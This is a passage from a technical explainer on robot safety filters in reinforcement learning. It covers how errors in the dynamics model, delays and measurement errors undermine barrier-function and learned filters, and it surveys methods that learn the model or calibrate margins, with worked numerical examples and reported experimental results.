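The collision and iteration counts are averages. ACS had the fewest collisions on both robots, but the arm still averaged about one collision every four episodes. On the arm, ACS succeeded in only three more episodes out of 50 than USL, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PPO succeeded most often because it took direct routes regardless of collisions.

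### Simulator, dynamics model or critic

The methods differ in what they have to query while the machine is running.

| Method | Query | Typical work per correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling with a critic | Estimated risk of one action | $1/p$ draws on average |
| ISSA | Simulated result of one action | Several queries in each direction |
| Park and colleagues' filter | Predicted result of a whole sequence | 757 sequences of 20 steps in the obstacle course |
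| USL | Critic's estimate and its slope | Up to 20 steps |
| ACS | Critic's estimate and its slope | 2 to 7 steps on average on the real robots |

ISSA and the filter of Park and colleagues need only the predicted outcome of each action, so they also work with a simulator that cannot compute gradients, or with a cost that jumps at the limit, as it did in the intersection test when two cars touched. Queries for different samples can run in parallel, whereas each gradient step has to wait for the previous one. But before every search, the layer has to set the simulator or model to the machine's current state, including the positions of any obstacles.

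USL and ACS avoid this because their critics need only the measured state and an action, but both methods lose the guarantee. Chen and colleagues state that without a dynamics model, no method can rule out violations during training. Following the critic's gradient, like choosing among sampled actions, tends to favour actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

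## What an error in the dynamics model does

An error in a safety layer's prediction shifts the boundary between the actions the layer allows and the ones it corrects.

### Weak brakes

Suppose the filter's model says that the cart can brake at 4 m/s², but worn brakes deliver only 3 m/s². At 8 m/s, the model gives a stopping distance of 8 m. A filter that intervenes as late as possible therefore lets the cart coast to 8 m from the wall and then brakes fully. The real cart needs $64/(2\times3)\approx10.7$ m, so it hits the wall at

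$$\sqrt{8^2-2\times3\times8}=4\text{ m/s}.$$

The filter measures the cart's distance and speed at every step, but the cart still crashes. By the time the measurements show that it is slowing down too gradually, the brakes are already fully on.

Planning for 3 m/s² prevents the crash, because full braking from 8 m/s then starts at 10.7 m. If the brakes are sound, this wastes 2.7 m. The wasted distance grows with the square of the speed, from 0.7 m at 4 m/s to 6 m at 12 m/s.

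A filter that intervenes earlier may tolerate the same error. The barrier filter with $\kappa=1$ starts to slow the cart 16 m from the wall. If the policy keeps proposing to coast, the filter never commands more than about 3 m/s², so brakes that reach only 3 m/s² still stop the cart in time. But if the brakes deliver only 75% of the commanded braking, every correction is too weak, and the cart hits the wall at about 2 m/s. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) covers errors of this kind, in which the delivered action lies between two fixed multiples of the commanded one (here, 0.75 and 1).

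### An error margin for the barrier constraint

The same precaution works for any barrier if the engineer can bound the model's error. Let the real system follow

$$\dot s=f(s)+B(s)\,a+e,$$

where $e$ is the part of the motion that the model leaves out. The barrier's real rate of change is then the predicted rate plus $\nabla h^\top e$. If the length of $e$ is at most $\varepsilon$, this extra term can be no lower than $-\|\nabla h\|\,\varepsilon$, which happens when the error points in the direction in which $h$ falls fastest. The filter subtracts this worst case from its prediction:

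$$\nabla h^\top f+\nabla h^\top B\,a-\|\nabla h\|\,\varepsilon\;\ge\;-\kappa h.$$

Any action that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the original barrier condition on the real system. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, the constraint remains linear in the action, so the filter can still use a quadratic program. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) calls the subtracted quantity a compensation term. Predictive filters use a similar margin when they tighten their constraints along the horizon.

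For the cart, only the acceleration is uncertain, by up to 1 m/s². The barrier $h=d-v^2/8$ changes by $v/4$ for each unit of speed, so the margin is $v/4$ and the constraint becomes

$$a\;\le\;\frac{4\kappa h}{v}-5.$$

At the edge of the safe region, where $h=0$, this requires a braking command of 5 m/s², but the largest possible command is 4. The margin exposes a second problem, which is that the barrier itself assumes brakes that the cart does not have. With $h=d-v^2/6$ instead, the margin is $v/3$ and the constraint is

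$$a\;\le\;\frac{3\kappa h}{v}-4.$$

At the edge, the filter now commands 4 m/s² and gets at least 3 m/s², which is enough. With $\kappa=1$, it starts slowing the cart at 21.3 m instead of 16 m.

Even without a margin, a small model error can cause only a small violation. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended barrier theory to systems whose dynamics differ from the model. Suppose the error lowers $\dot h$ by at most $\delta$, so the real system satisfies only $\dot h\ge-\kappa h-\delta$. When $h$ reaches $-\delta/\kappa$, the right-hand side is zero and $h$ can fall no further. For example, if a drone's action sets its velocity and wind pushes it towards a boundary at 0.2 m/s, a filter with $\kappa=1$ lets it drift at most 20 cm past the boundary. Moving the filter's boundary 20 cm inward would keep the drone within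 the original one. This works only if the machine can always act strongly enough to satisfy the constraint, which the cart with weak brakes cannot.

In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the safety filter on a real delivery robot treated each obstacle as larger than it was. This buffer may have helped the robot avoid collisions. It had none, even though its safety values occasionally fell slightly below zero, possibly because of model error or measurement noise.

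### When the bound is wrong

The guarantee holds only while the real error stays within the bound. If oil on the floor reduces the cart's braking to 2 m/s², a filter designed for 3 m/s² still lets the cart come within 10.7 m of the wall at 8 m/s. Even at full braking, the cart then hits the wall at 4.6 m/s.

Knoedler, So and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Safety on the Fly* that engineers could estimate the bound from data. On a real quadcopter, a filter that treated model errors as bounded disturbances performed better than one that did not allow for them. But the estimate may be wrong in conditions the data don't cover, such as an oily floor when all the recordings were made on a dry one.

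A set of alternative models has the same weakness as a numerical bound. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) uses many candidate models, for example with different payloads, and enforces the barrier condition for every candidate that fits the recent motion well enough. The proof requires at least one of these candidates to predict, for every available action, an effect no safer than the real one. The controller cannot identify this candidate, so AL-Sunni and colleagues set the required fit by experiment. Enforcing the condition for all candidates would remove this choice but restrict the policy most, and the guarantee would still fail if no candidate met the proof's requirement.

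### Wrong parameters

Model errors differ in how easily an engineer can bound them, and in whether they can make a correction push in the wrong direction.

The simplest error is a wrong number in otherwise correct equations. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai consider errors in the mass, rotational inertia and centre of mass of a robot's parts, such as when an arm picks up a heavy object. An engineer can often bound these errors with a range for each number.

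However, a wrong mass changes the effect of the action, so the error grows with the size of the correction. Shih and colleagues criticise earlier barrier methods for assuming that the error does not depend on the action. If the true matrix can differ from $B$ by at most $\varepsilon_B$, the worst-case contribution of an action to $\dot h$ is

$$\nabla h^\top B\,a-\|\nabla h\|\,\varepsilon_B\,\|a\|.$$

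If $\|\nabla h\|\,\varepsilon_B$ is larger than $\|\nabla h^\top B\|$, this is negative for every action except zero. The filter then cannot determine which direction is safe, and a stronger correction makes the worst case worse. The error is far below this threshold for brakes that deliver between 75% and 100% of the command, because braking always slows the cart.

### Missing effects

A model can also leave out an effect. ShieldNN's bicycle model has no tyre slip, so its filter can command a turn that needs more than twice the grip of ordinary tyres. A larger safety distance can compensate if the car only turns less sharply than predicted. But on many tyres, the sideways force falls once the slip exceeds a certain angle. Steering further then makes the car turn less, while the model predicts that it will turn more. A wider margin in the constraint would make the filter steer even further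 and make the error worse.

When a robot arm touches a table, its downward motion stops almost at once. If the dynamics model leaves out the table, its error jumps at contact from nearly zero to a very large value. An error bound large enough to cover that jump would rule out most actions, even when the arm is nowhere near the table.

### Delays and time steps

A delay makes the correction take effect late. If the cart's brakes respond 0.1 s late at 8 m/s, the cart travels another 0.8 m before braking and hits the wall at 2.5 m/s. When the longest delay is known, the filter can subtract the distance covered during that delay from the distance available for braking, or predict the state in which the action will take effect. In an oscillating machine, a late correction can push in the wrong direction, because the machine may already be swinging back.

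*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) tested barrier filters on a simulated Segway that had to stay within 0.5 m of a point. An ordinary filter kept the Segway within this limit when the filter acted 40 times a second, but not at 20 times a second or with an input delay of 30 ms. A constraint that allowed for the time between actions and for errors in the estimated state kept the Segway within the limit.

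Delays and modelling errors both caused failures in the hardware tests of *Layered Safety* (2026), in which people rolled balls at a four-legged robot. A predictive filter failed because it updated too slowly. A faster filter failed because it was short-sighted and its model put no limit on changes in the robot's velocity. Combining the two filters gave the highest success rate in every experiment.

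Coarse time steps can cause errors even when the equations are exact. Suppose a filter simulates an emergency stop to find how far the cart will travel, but calculates its position only every 0.5 s. At 0.9 m/s the cart stops after 0.1 m, well before the first 0.5 s step ends. If the simulation keeps applying the same deceleration, it puts the cart 5 cm behind its starting point at 0.5 s, so the largest calculated distance is zero. A slightly higher speed also gives zero, so slowing down makes no difference in the filter's calculation. Knoedler and colleagues reduce this error by fitting a smooth curve through the calculated points and using the curve's maximum.

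### Wrong measurements

An exact model can still give a wrong prediction if it starts from the wrong state. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) demonstrates this on a real Segway whose vision-based position estimate could be off by up to 0.4 m. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the safe region while the true position left it. A filter that allowed for an error of 0.4 m kept both positions inside.

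A measurement error can also make the filter correct in the wrong direction. Suppose a robot must pass a post with 0.5 m of clearance, and its sensors place the post 0.2 m to the right of its path when it is really 0.2 m to the left. The filter moves the path 0.3 m to the left, which reduces the real clearance from 0.2 m to 0.1 m. If the filter allowed for an error of 0.4 m, it would move the path 0.7 m to the left, and the robot would clear the post by the required 0.5 m. But this needs enough free space. If the robot is very close to a post that could be on either side, no steering direction leads away from all of the post's possible positions. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) points out that some filters for uncertain states require a single control direction that is safe for all possible states.

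In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) construct a barrier filter without knowing the size of the measurement error in advance. According to the 2026 paper, however, robust barrier filters of this type use two settings that stay fixed regardless of the size of the error, so violations are still possible.

### Changing the mass but not the model

The most direct way to test a filter's tolerance for model error is to change the machine without changing the filter. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulation. Its policy chooses an action and how long to hold it, since longer intervals reduce communication and computing. The filter uses a linear model to predict the machine's angle at the end of the interval. If the predicted angle exceeds a threshold, the filter switches to a backup controller and the shortest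 interval.

Haroon and colleagues set the mass of each machine to 0.7 and 1.3 times its nominal value but kept the nominal mass in the filter and the backup controller. The table gives the share of steps on which the filter was active, averaged over 100 episodes per setting.

| Simulated machine | 0.7 × mass | Nominal mass | 1.3 × mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 30.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Pole on a cart | 13.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
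| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pendulum remained stable in all 100 episodes when its mass was 0.7 times the nominal value. At this mass, a conventional method that used the nominal model to choose the intervals but had no such filter failed on both the pendulum and the pole.

A lighter mass caused more trouble because, in the pendulum's equations, the motor's effect is inversely proportional to the mass, while the acceleration due to gravity doesn't depend on it. At 0.7 times the modelled mass, the same torque has 43% more effect than the model predicts, so the pendulum swings faster than expected. At 1.3 times the modelled mass, the torque has 23% less effect. The filter's activity also varied widely between episodes with the lighter pendulum (standard deviation 25 percentage points). The filter corrected little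 in episodes that started near upright but intervened repeatedly in those that started at larger angles.

The planar quadrotor had a wider safety margin, which absorbed the change in mass. In the three-dimensional test, the filter never intervened, so the test does not show whether its backup controller would have worked. Haroon and colleagues' stability proof does not cover that controller, and in the linear model, deviations under it grow by about 19% per step.

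### Why intervention rates are not failure rates

How often a filter intervenes can be a misleading measure of safety. Frequent interventions may be preventing accidents or blocking harmless actions, and interventions may be rare because the policy is safe or because the filter fails to detect danger. Suppose the cart with weak brakes starts 30 m from the wall at 8 m/s and the policy always proposes to coast. The filter that plans for braking at 4 m/s² is active for about 33% of the time before the cart hits the wall. The filter that plans for 3 m/s² is active for about 52% of the time, and the cart stops safely.

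The filter's activity rate also depends on the policy. Haroon and colleagues trained a second policy on pendulums of randomly varied mass. At 0.7 times the nominal mass, the filter's activity was 30.5% with the first policy and zero with the second, although the error in the filter's model was the same.

When Haroon and colleagues disturbed the three-dimensional quadrotor's thrust, the filter still never intervened. The filter monitors the quadrotor's tilt, while a thrust disturbance mainly changes its height, so the filter's activity of 0% is little evidence that the quadrotor kept a safe height.

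*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) tested a filter with a 10 mm margin on a simulated robot that had to keep its payload clear of battery terminals. Without the filter, the hazard rate was 26.9%. The filter reduced it to 9.4% when the measured terminal positions had errors of 20 mm. When the filter instead underestimated the payload's size by 10 mm, it intervened less often and the hazard rate was 12.0%, even though the error was half as large. Underestimating the payload made every clearance look too large, whereas the position errors were independent and could make a clearance look either too large or too small.

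### A robot dog on an oily floor

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) reports intervention rates and collisions for a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The robot had to get through a course of walls and round obstacles, first on a normal floor and then with an oil-soaked tarpaulin just before the first obstacle.

Lin and colleagues compared two filters. Agile But Safe (ABS) is a learned filter that switches to a recovery policy when it predicts a collision, but it does not adapt to conditions outside its training. Their own filter, OCR, models the robot as a simple vehicle that follows its commanded speed and turning rate, subject to the worst disturbance within a bound that is updated from the robot's recent motion. The table shows the results of ten runs per row, all with the same learned policy.

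| Floor | Filter | Collisions | Filter active | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 1 | – | 1.67 m/s |
| Normal | ABS | 1 | 2% | 1.59 m/s |
| Normal | OCR | 0 | 64% | 0.94 m/s |
| Oily | None | 9 | – | 1.38 m/s |
| Oily | ABS | 8 | 3% | 1.49 m/s |
| Oily | OCR | 1 | 60% | 0.90 m/s |

With ABS, collisions rose from one on the normal floor to eight on the oily floor, while the filter's activity barely changed. The filter intervened too late, and the robot slid into the obstacle. OCR was slightly less active on the oily floor than on the normal one but prevented most of the collisions. However, Lin and colleagues averaged activity and speed over successful runs only, so the 3% for ABS comes from two runs and excludes all eight collisions.

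They also tested OCR with four other controllers. Across all five, the robot without a filter collided in 31 of 50 runs on the normal floor and 48 of 50 on the oily one. With OCR, it collided in 1 run on the normal floor and 9 on the oily one.

In simulation, Lin and colleagues ran OCR without its estimate of the disturbance. With the same learned policy, the intervention rate rose only from 59% to 62%, but the collision rate rose from 9% to 35%. The small change in the intervention rate therefore greatly understates how much the estimate mattered for safety.

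OCR's remaining collisions have several possible causes. The real disturbance can exceed the estimated bound, and the robot can hit something before the estimate adjusts to a change in the floor. Lin and colleagues also name errors in the learned safety function. A larger bound would prevent some of these collisions but make the robot more likely to stall among closely spaced obstacles, which can already happen when the estimated disturbance is large. To get the robot through narrow corridors, Lin and colleagues had to remove a safety margin that compensated for errors in the learned function and make the filter ignore obstacles outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot.

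## Filters that learn their dynamics model

A filter corrects actions near the edge of the safe region, so its dynamics model must be accurate there. But data from that area is the most dangerous to collect. The cart's filter, for example, needs an accurate model of braking at high speed. A cart that has only driven slowly has no data on this, and testing the brakes at high speed near the wall could cause a crash.

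A learned model can avoid this problem if it also estimates its own uncertainty. The filter keeps the machine where uncertainty is low, the machine collects data at the edge of that region, and the model becomes reliable a little further out. This works only if the estimated uncertainty is high wherever the model is badly wrong and the machine has some data to start with.

### A Gaussian process for the model's error

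Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, start from approximate equations and learn only what these leave out. They write the dynamics as

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t)+g(s_t)\,a_t+d(s_t),$$

where the engineer supplies $f$ and $g$, and $d$ is the unknown error. Every recorded step gives one measurement of $d$, the observed next state minus the predicted one.

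A Gaussian process turns these measurements into an estimate $\mu(s)$ of the error in any state, with a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. The standard deviation is small near recorded states and rises to a large default value far from them. The barriers are linear functions of the state, $h=p^\top s+q$, and the filter requires

$$p^\top\big(f(s)+g(s)\,a+\mu(s)\big)+q-k\,|p|^\top\sigma(s)\;\ge\;(1-\eta)\,h(s).$$

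Here $|p|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $p$, and $\eta$ is the largest fraction of $h$ that the system may lose in one step. With $k=2$, the margin covers the error in any one state with about 95% probability. This margin varies from state to state and shrinks as data arrives, unlike the fixed margin used with a known error bound.

Suppose a drone's action sets its velocity, an unknown wind blows towards a boundary 1 m away, and the filter acts every 0.1 s with $\eta=0.1$. The distance may shrink by at most 0.1 m per step, so the drone may approach at up to 1 m/s, including the wind. The Gaussian process might estimate the wind at 0.2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s where the drone has flown often, so the filter allows for 0.3 m/s of wind and lets the policy command up to 0.7 m/s towards the boundary. In areas where the drone has never flown, the estimate might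 be zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, so the filter allows for 1 m/s and permits no approach. Flying along the edge of the familiar area lowers the uncertainty just beyond it, so the filter gradually lets the drone go further.

This extrapolation assumes that the error changes gradually from state to state. If a fan blows across a narrow strip of the room, the standard deviation can be small just inside the strip even though the estimate there is wrong.

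Cheng and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 rad of upright. The nominal model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. The filter kept the pendulum in the safe region throughout training with both learning algorithms tested, TRPO and DDPG. Without the filter, both algorithms severely violated the limit.

The 40% errors in mass and length compound. The motor's effect on the pendulum is inversely proportional to the mass times the square of the length, so a given torque has $1.4^3\approx2.7$ times the effect that the nominal model predicts. This error depends on the action, but the Gaussian process estimates an error that depends only on the state. It can learn the average error for the actions usually taken in a state, but the filter's corrections may be quite different from those actions. This was less of a problem in the test because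 the corrections were stronger than planned instead of weaker. The motor was also powerful, since gravity accelerates the pendulum at about 12 rad/s² at the edge of the safe region and the motor can accelerate it at up to 45 rad/s² in the other direction.

In a second simulation, the policy controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay at least 2 m from its neighbours. The nominal model ignored drag and predicted the other drivers' behaviour poorly. No run with the filter violated the limit, while almost all runs without it had collisions.

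Cheng and colleagues prove that the system stays in the safe region with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the true error lies outside the margin. The proof assumes that the barrier is valid, which they call a significant assumption, and that the quadratic program never needs slack. If the program does need slack, but never more than $\epsilon$ in the region or slightly outside it, $h$ can fall as low as $-\epsilon/\eta$.

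The proof also requires the margin to cover the error in every state the system visits. As with the per-step guarantee of Wabersich and colleagues, 95% coverage in each state does not ensure this. Errors in neighbouring states are closely related, which makes it more likely that the margin covers the error in every visited state, but the probability can still be well below 95%.

The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of records, so Cheng and colleagues used only the latest batch of about 1,000. Once the policy has learned to stay near upright, that batch contains few states near the edge. The uncertainty there rises again, and the filter becomes more cautious.

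### A linear model with extra variables

In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) fit the whole dynamics model to data, without a nominal model. The model's form keeps the barrier constraint linear in the action. The method uses Koopman theory, which describes a non-linear system with additional variables so that its motion becomes linear.

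For example, suppose the current $i$ in a motor halves at every step and the temperature rises by $i^2$. The temperature is not a linear function of the current. But if $q=i^2$ becomes a variable of its own, $q$ falls to a quarter at every step and the temperature rises by $q$, so every rule is linear. Actions complicate this. If the action $a$ adds to the current, the next value of $q$ is

$$\left(\tfrac{i}{2}+a\right)^2=\tfrac{q}{4}+i\,a+a^2,$$

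and the last two terms are not linear in the action. A linear model can only approximate them.

Kushwaha and Biron use the model

$$z_{t+1}\approx Az_t+Ba_t,$$

where $z$ contains the original measurements and 32 bump-shaped functions centred on typical states. They fit the matrices $A$ and $B$ to 10,000 steps of random actions. Because $B$ is constant, an action has the same predicted effect in every state. The linear layer of Dalal and colleagues is more flexible in this respect, since its slope $g(s)$ varies with the state.

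To find the margin, they test the model on 2,000 steps that they did not use for fitting. For each step, they calculate how far the barrier's predicted value was from its actual value. The margin $\rho$ is the 95th percentile of these errors, and the filter requires

$$h(Az_t+Ba_t)\;\ge\;(1-\eta)\,h(z_t)+\rho.$$

An error in a variable that does not affect the barrier therefore does not widen the margin.

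Kushwaha and Biron tested SAC alone, SAC with a Lagrangian penalty, and SAC with their filter on six simulated tasks, using three random seeds per task. The cart had a position limit, the quadrotor a minimum height, and the two running robots (Walker and HalfCheetah) a speed limit.

| Task | Margin $\rho$ | Unsafe steps, SAC | Unsafe steps, Lagrangian | Unsafe steps, filter | Return, SAC | Return, filter |
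|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, balancing | 0.0009 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0% | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| Pole on a cart, tracking | 0.0009 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 0% | 95.6 | 97.0 |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 196.0 | 195.5 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 195.8 | 170.6 |
| Walker | 0.698 | 77.8% | 3.3% | 37.0% | 3,803 | 2,607 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 97.9% | 97.7% | 82.8% | 7,741 | 2,290 |

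The results for the cart are doubtful. The cart had to stay within 0.2 m of the centre, so its distance from the nearer limit can never exceed 0.2 m, but Kushwaha and Biron report a minimum barrier value of 1.94 for the balancing task. The average safety cost in that task was also 9.6 per episode both with and without the filter. This may be because they counted violations against a looser limit than the one used for the cost. The quadrotor's tracking results have a similar discrepancy. The share of unsafe steps fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, while the average cost rose slightly, from 31.4 to 32.3.

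On the running robots, the filter failed to enforce the limit. Their speed changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground. The linear model cannot reproduce these changes, so the margin is large. Satisfying the constraint then often requires more than the motors can deliver, and the quadratic program uses slack to relax it.

Kushwaha and Biron also argue that the constraint becomes trivial when the robot is far above the speed limit, because the right-hand side is negative. But the predicted barrier value on the left is negative too. At the Walker's lowest barrier value, $-7.81$, and with $\eta=0.9$, the constraint is more likely to be impossible to satisfy than trivial, because it requires the barrier to rise to about $-0.08$ in a single step.

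The margin is still a useful warning because an engineer can calculate it before training the policy. In these tests, reported violations were few when the margin was small and many when it was large.

### What calibration on past data can promise

A margin taken from past errors covers the next error with at least a chosen probability, provided that error comes from the same source. With 99 past errors, the next one is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest past error is at most 5%. Conformal prediction is based on this argument, which holds whatever the distribution of the errors.

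Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that learning generally breaks the condition that the errors come from the same source. They collected their calibration data before training, and the policy later takes the machine to different states. A walking robot that acts at random soon falls over, so data collected from it contain little of the fast running that a speed limit is supposed to prevent. Kushwaha and Biron recommend comparing the actual errors with the margin as training proceeds.

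Even without any such change, the guarantee covers only one step. Suppose an engineer wants a 98% chance that the margin holds throughout an episode of 1,000 steps with two barriers. If the allowed 2% chance of failure is divided equally among the 2,000 checks, each check may fail with probability at most 0.00001. A finite margin at that level requires at least 99,999 calibration records. With 2,000 records, the formula gives an infinite margin, and no action satisfies the constraint.

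### Treating disagreement as failure

Dyna-SAuR, the filter of Eisele and colleagues, starts with a definition of failure and a set of recorded steps. It needs no equations or hand-designed barrier. Seven neural networks learn from the recorded steps to predict the next state. The networks make almost the same prediction where there are many recorded steps, and their predictions usually differ elsewhere. Dyna-SAuR counts a state and action as certain if the uncertainty due to this disagreement is below a threshold.

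The filter trains entirely in simulated runs of the learned model. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and stays in the region where the model's predictions are certain. If the run enters a failure state or leaves that region, the filter receives −100 and the run ends. The filter therefore also learns to avoid states from which the machine will inevitably leave that region.

In each state, the filter divides the range of actions with a plane and permits the actions on one side of it, those with $w^\top a\ge b$. It then projects the policy's proposal onto the permitted side. A neural network chooses the plane by producing a single vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1:

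$$w=\frac{u}{\|u\|},\qquad b=(2\|u\|-1)\,\big(|w_1|+\dots+|w_n|\big).$$

The vector points towards the permitted side, and a longer vector makes the filter stricter. If every control ranges from −1 to 1, the filter permits almost every action when the length is near 0, half of them when it is 0.5, and almost none when it is near 1.

For example, let $u=(0.45,\,0.6)$, which has a length of 0.75. Then $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $b=0.5\times1.4=0.7$. If the policy proposes $(0,\,0.5)$, then $w^\top a$ is 0.4, which is 0.3 below $b$. The filter moves the action by 0.3 in the direction of $w$, to $(0.18,\,0.74)$.

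An earlier method, DH-RL, trained a network to produce $w$ and $b$ directly. This makes the search harder, because doubling both gives the same plane, and many combinations give planes that miss the range of actions. When Eisele and colleagues made their own filter produce $w$ and $b$ directly, it did not learn reliably on either of their tasks.

A single plane is enough for a control-affine system over a short step, but a linear constraint like this cannot describe separate safe regions. The plane also always permits some actions, so the projection has a solution even in an irrecoverable state, though that solution may be unsafe.

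Training penalises the length of $u$, which discourages unnecessary restrictions on actions. Without this penalty, the filter still worked on the simpler task, but the policy received less reward.

### How the permitted region grows

In each round, the policy controls the real system for 40,000 steps with the filter switched on. Dyna-SAuR adds these steps to the records, retrains the networks, and then trains a new filter and policy. Some of the new records come from the edge of the region where the networks' predictions are certain, so that region expands and the next filter can be less strict.

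The first test was a simulated pole on a cart. The cart had to reach a goal at 4.1 m on a track that ended at 4.8 m, while keeping the pole within 0.42 rad (24 degrees) of upright. The initial data came from a controller that balanced the pole far from the goal, so the region where the model was certain had to grow a long way. Across ten random seeds, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per seed and had the highest return of the safe learning methods.

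Eisele and colleagues also checked whether the networks were accurate wherever they agreed. They tested the models from the first five rounds of one run on a grid of cart positions and speeds, and on another of pole angles and speeds. Every prediction that the filter treated as certain had an error below 0.01, and the models were also accurate in a much larger region that the filter treated as uncertain. The threshold was therefore conservative in this test, which covered single-step predictions.

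The second test used the Walker, which has 17 state variables and six controls. It had to keep its height between 0.8 and 1.2 and lean by no more than 0.9 rad. Once both feet have left the ground, no action can stop it from rising too high, so the filter has to limit the push-off. Dyna-SAuR earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, an established safe learning method. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than PPO-Lagrangian, DH-RL and a model-based method without a filter.

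These counts leave out the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without any safety constraints. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 steps of this data for the cart and 4 million for the Walker. The Walker data came from a partly trained walking policy, with noise added and every second action replaced by a random one. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so the 4 million steps came from at least 8,000 episodes. The methods without access to this data received an equal number of uncounted steps, which makes the comparison fairer. But on a real robot, failures during uncounted steps would also cause damage.

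The Walker needs so much data because the plane permits a large part of the six-dimensional action space, and the model has to be accurate for every permitted action. Eisele and colleagues point out that logged data from any policy could replace their own. But logs from normal operation may not be enough, because they rarely contain actions as varied as those that random replacement provides.

Dyna-SAuR therefore addresses the circular problem much better for the cart than for the Walker. The region where the model is certain also grew less for the Walker, and performance stopped improving, which Eisele and colleagues describe as a limitation in systems with many variables. The method has no formal safety guarantee for the real system, because its safety depends on the learned model being accurate wherever the networks agree.

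### World models for robots with cameras

A robot that relies on camera images has no short list of measured variables to predict. A world model compresses the images and other recent observations into a list of numbers called the latent state, then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Researchers can train a filter on these predictions without moving the robot.

The filter learns a safety value that satisfies

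$$V(z)=\min\left\{l(z),\;\max_a V(z')\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state and $l(z)$ is a learned score that is negative in failure states. This is FAITH's recursion with the sign reversed. If the value after the proposed action would be at or below a threshold, the layer executes an action from a learned safety policy instead.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show how such a filter can be confidently wrong. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car among obstacles, and then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. They tested three earlier filters, all of which let the car hit an obstacle:

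- LatentSafe uses the learned value without any adjustment.
- UNISafe treats latent states as failures if an ensemble of predictors disagrees strongly about them, much as Dyna-SAuR does.
- AcoFi adjusts its threshold when the critic's estimate is higher than the target from the recursion.

UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside it. All the predictors learned from the same runs, so if the car moved 10 cm per step in those runs, they would all predict 10 cm in the zone, even if it actually moved 15 cm there. Disagreement can show that a situation is unfamiliar, but not that a familiar situation now has a different outcome. AcoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. Its estimate and its target both depend on the same world model, so they can match even when the model is wrong.

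### Predictions that drift back to familiar states

Long predictions can hide errors in another way. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent state space model, a widely used type of world model, on four simulated control tasks. They started 50-step predictions from familiar and unfamiliar states and measured the disagreement among five networks along the way.

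When a model predicts measured variables such as positions and speeds, its predictions usually become unstable if they start from an unfamiliar state, and the disagreement rises with the error. The world model's predictions instead drifted back towards latent states that were common in the training data, and the disagreement fell even though the real system would have gone elsewhere. Disagreement was a good indicator of single-step error but not of the error that built up over many steps.

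Berger and colleagues also found that this drift can make the predicted return too high when the familiar states have high rewards. It could make a safety value too optimistic in the same way. If a predicted run starts with a robot losing its balance but drifts back to normal walking, the filter will learn a value that treats the fall as avoidable. Berger and colleagues did not test safety filters, and they describe their visual evidence for the drift as observations rather than definitive findings.

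### Feedback from prediction errors

After every step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new observation. It calculates a radius from the recent distances, then searches for the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted state. If this value is too low, the safety policy takes over.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the value after the proposed action is 0.3. While the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the lowest value inside it might be 0.25, so the filter allows the action. If the prediction errors grow, the radius grows too and might include a state with a value of 0.05, in which case the filter would reject the same action.

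The radius adapts through a method called adaptive conformal inference. The designer chooses a target $\alpha$, the share of errors that may exceed the radius. The filter then updates a working value after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a larger radius. Cao and Bansal set $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, so each miss lowers the working value by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The two changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

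The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. The radius grew, the safety policy took over earlier, and the car avoided the obstacle.

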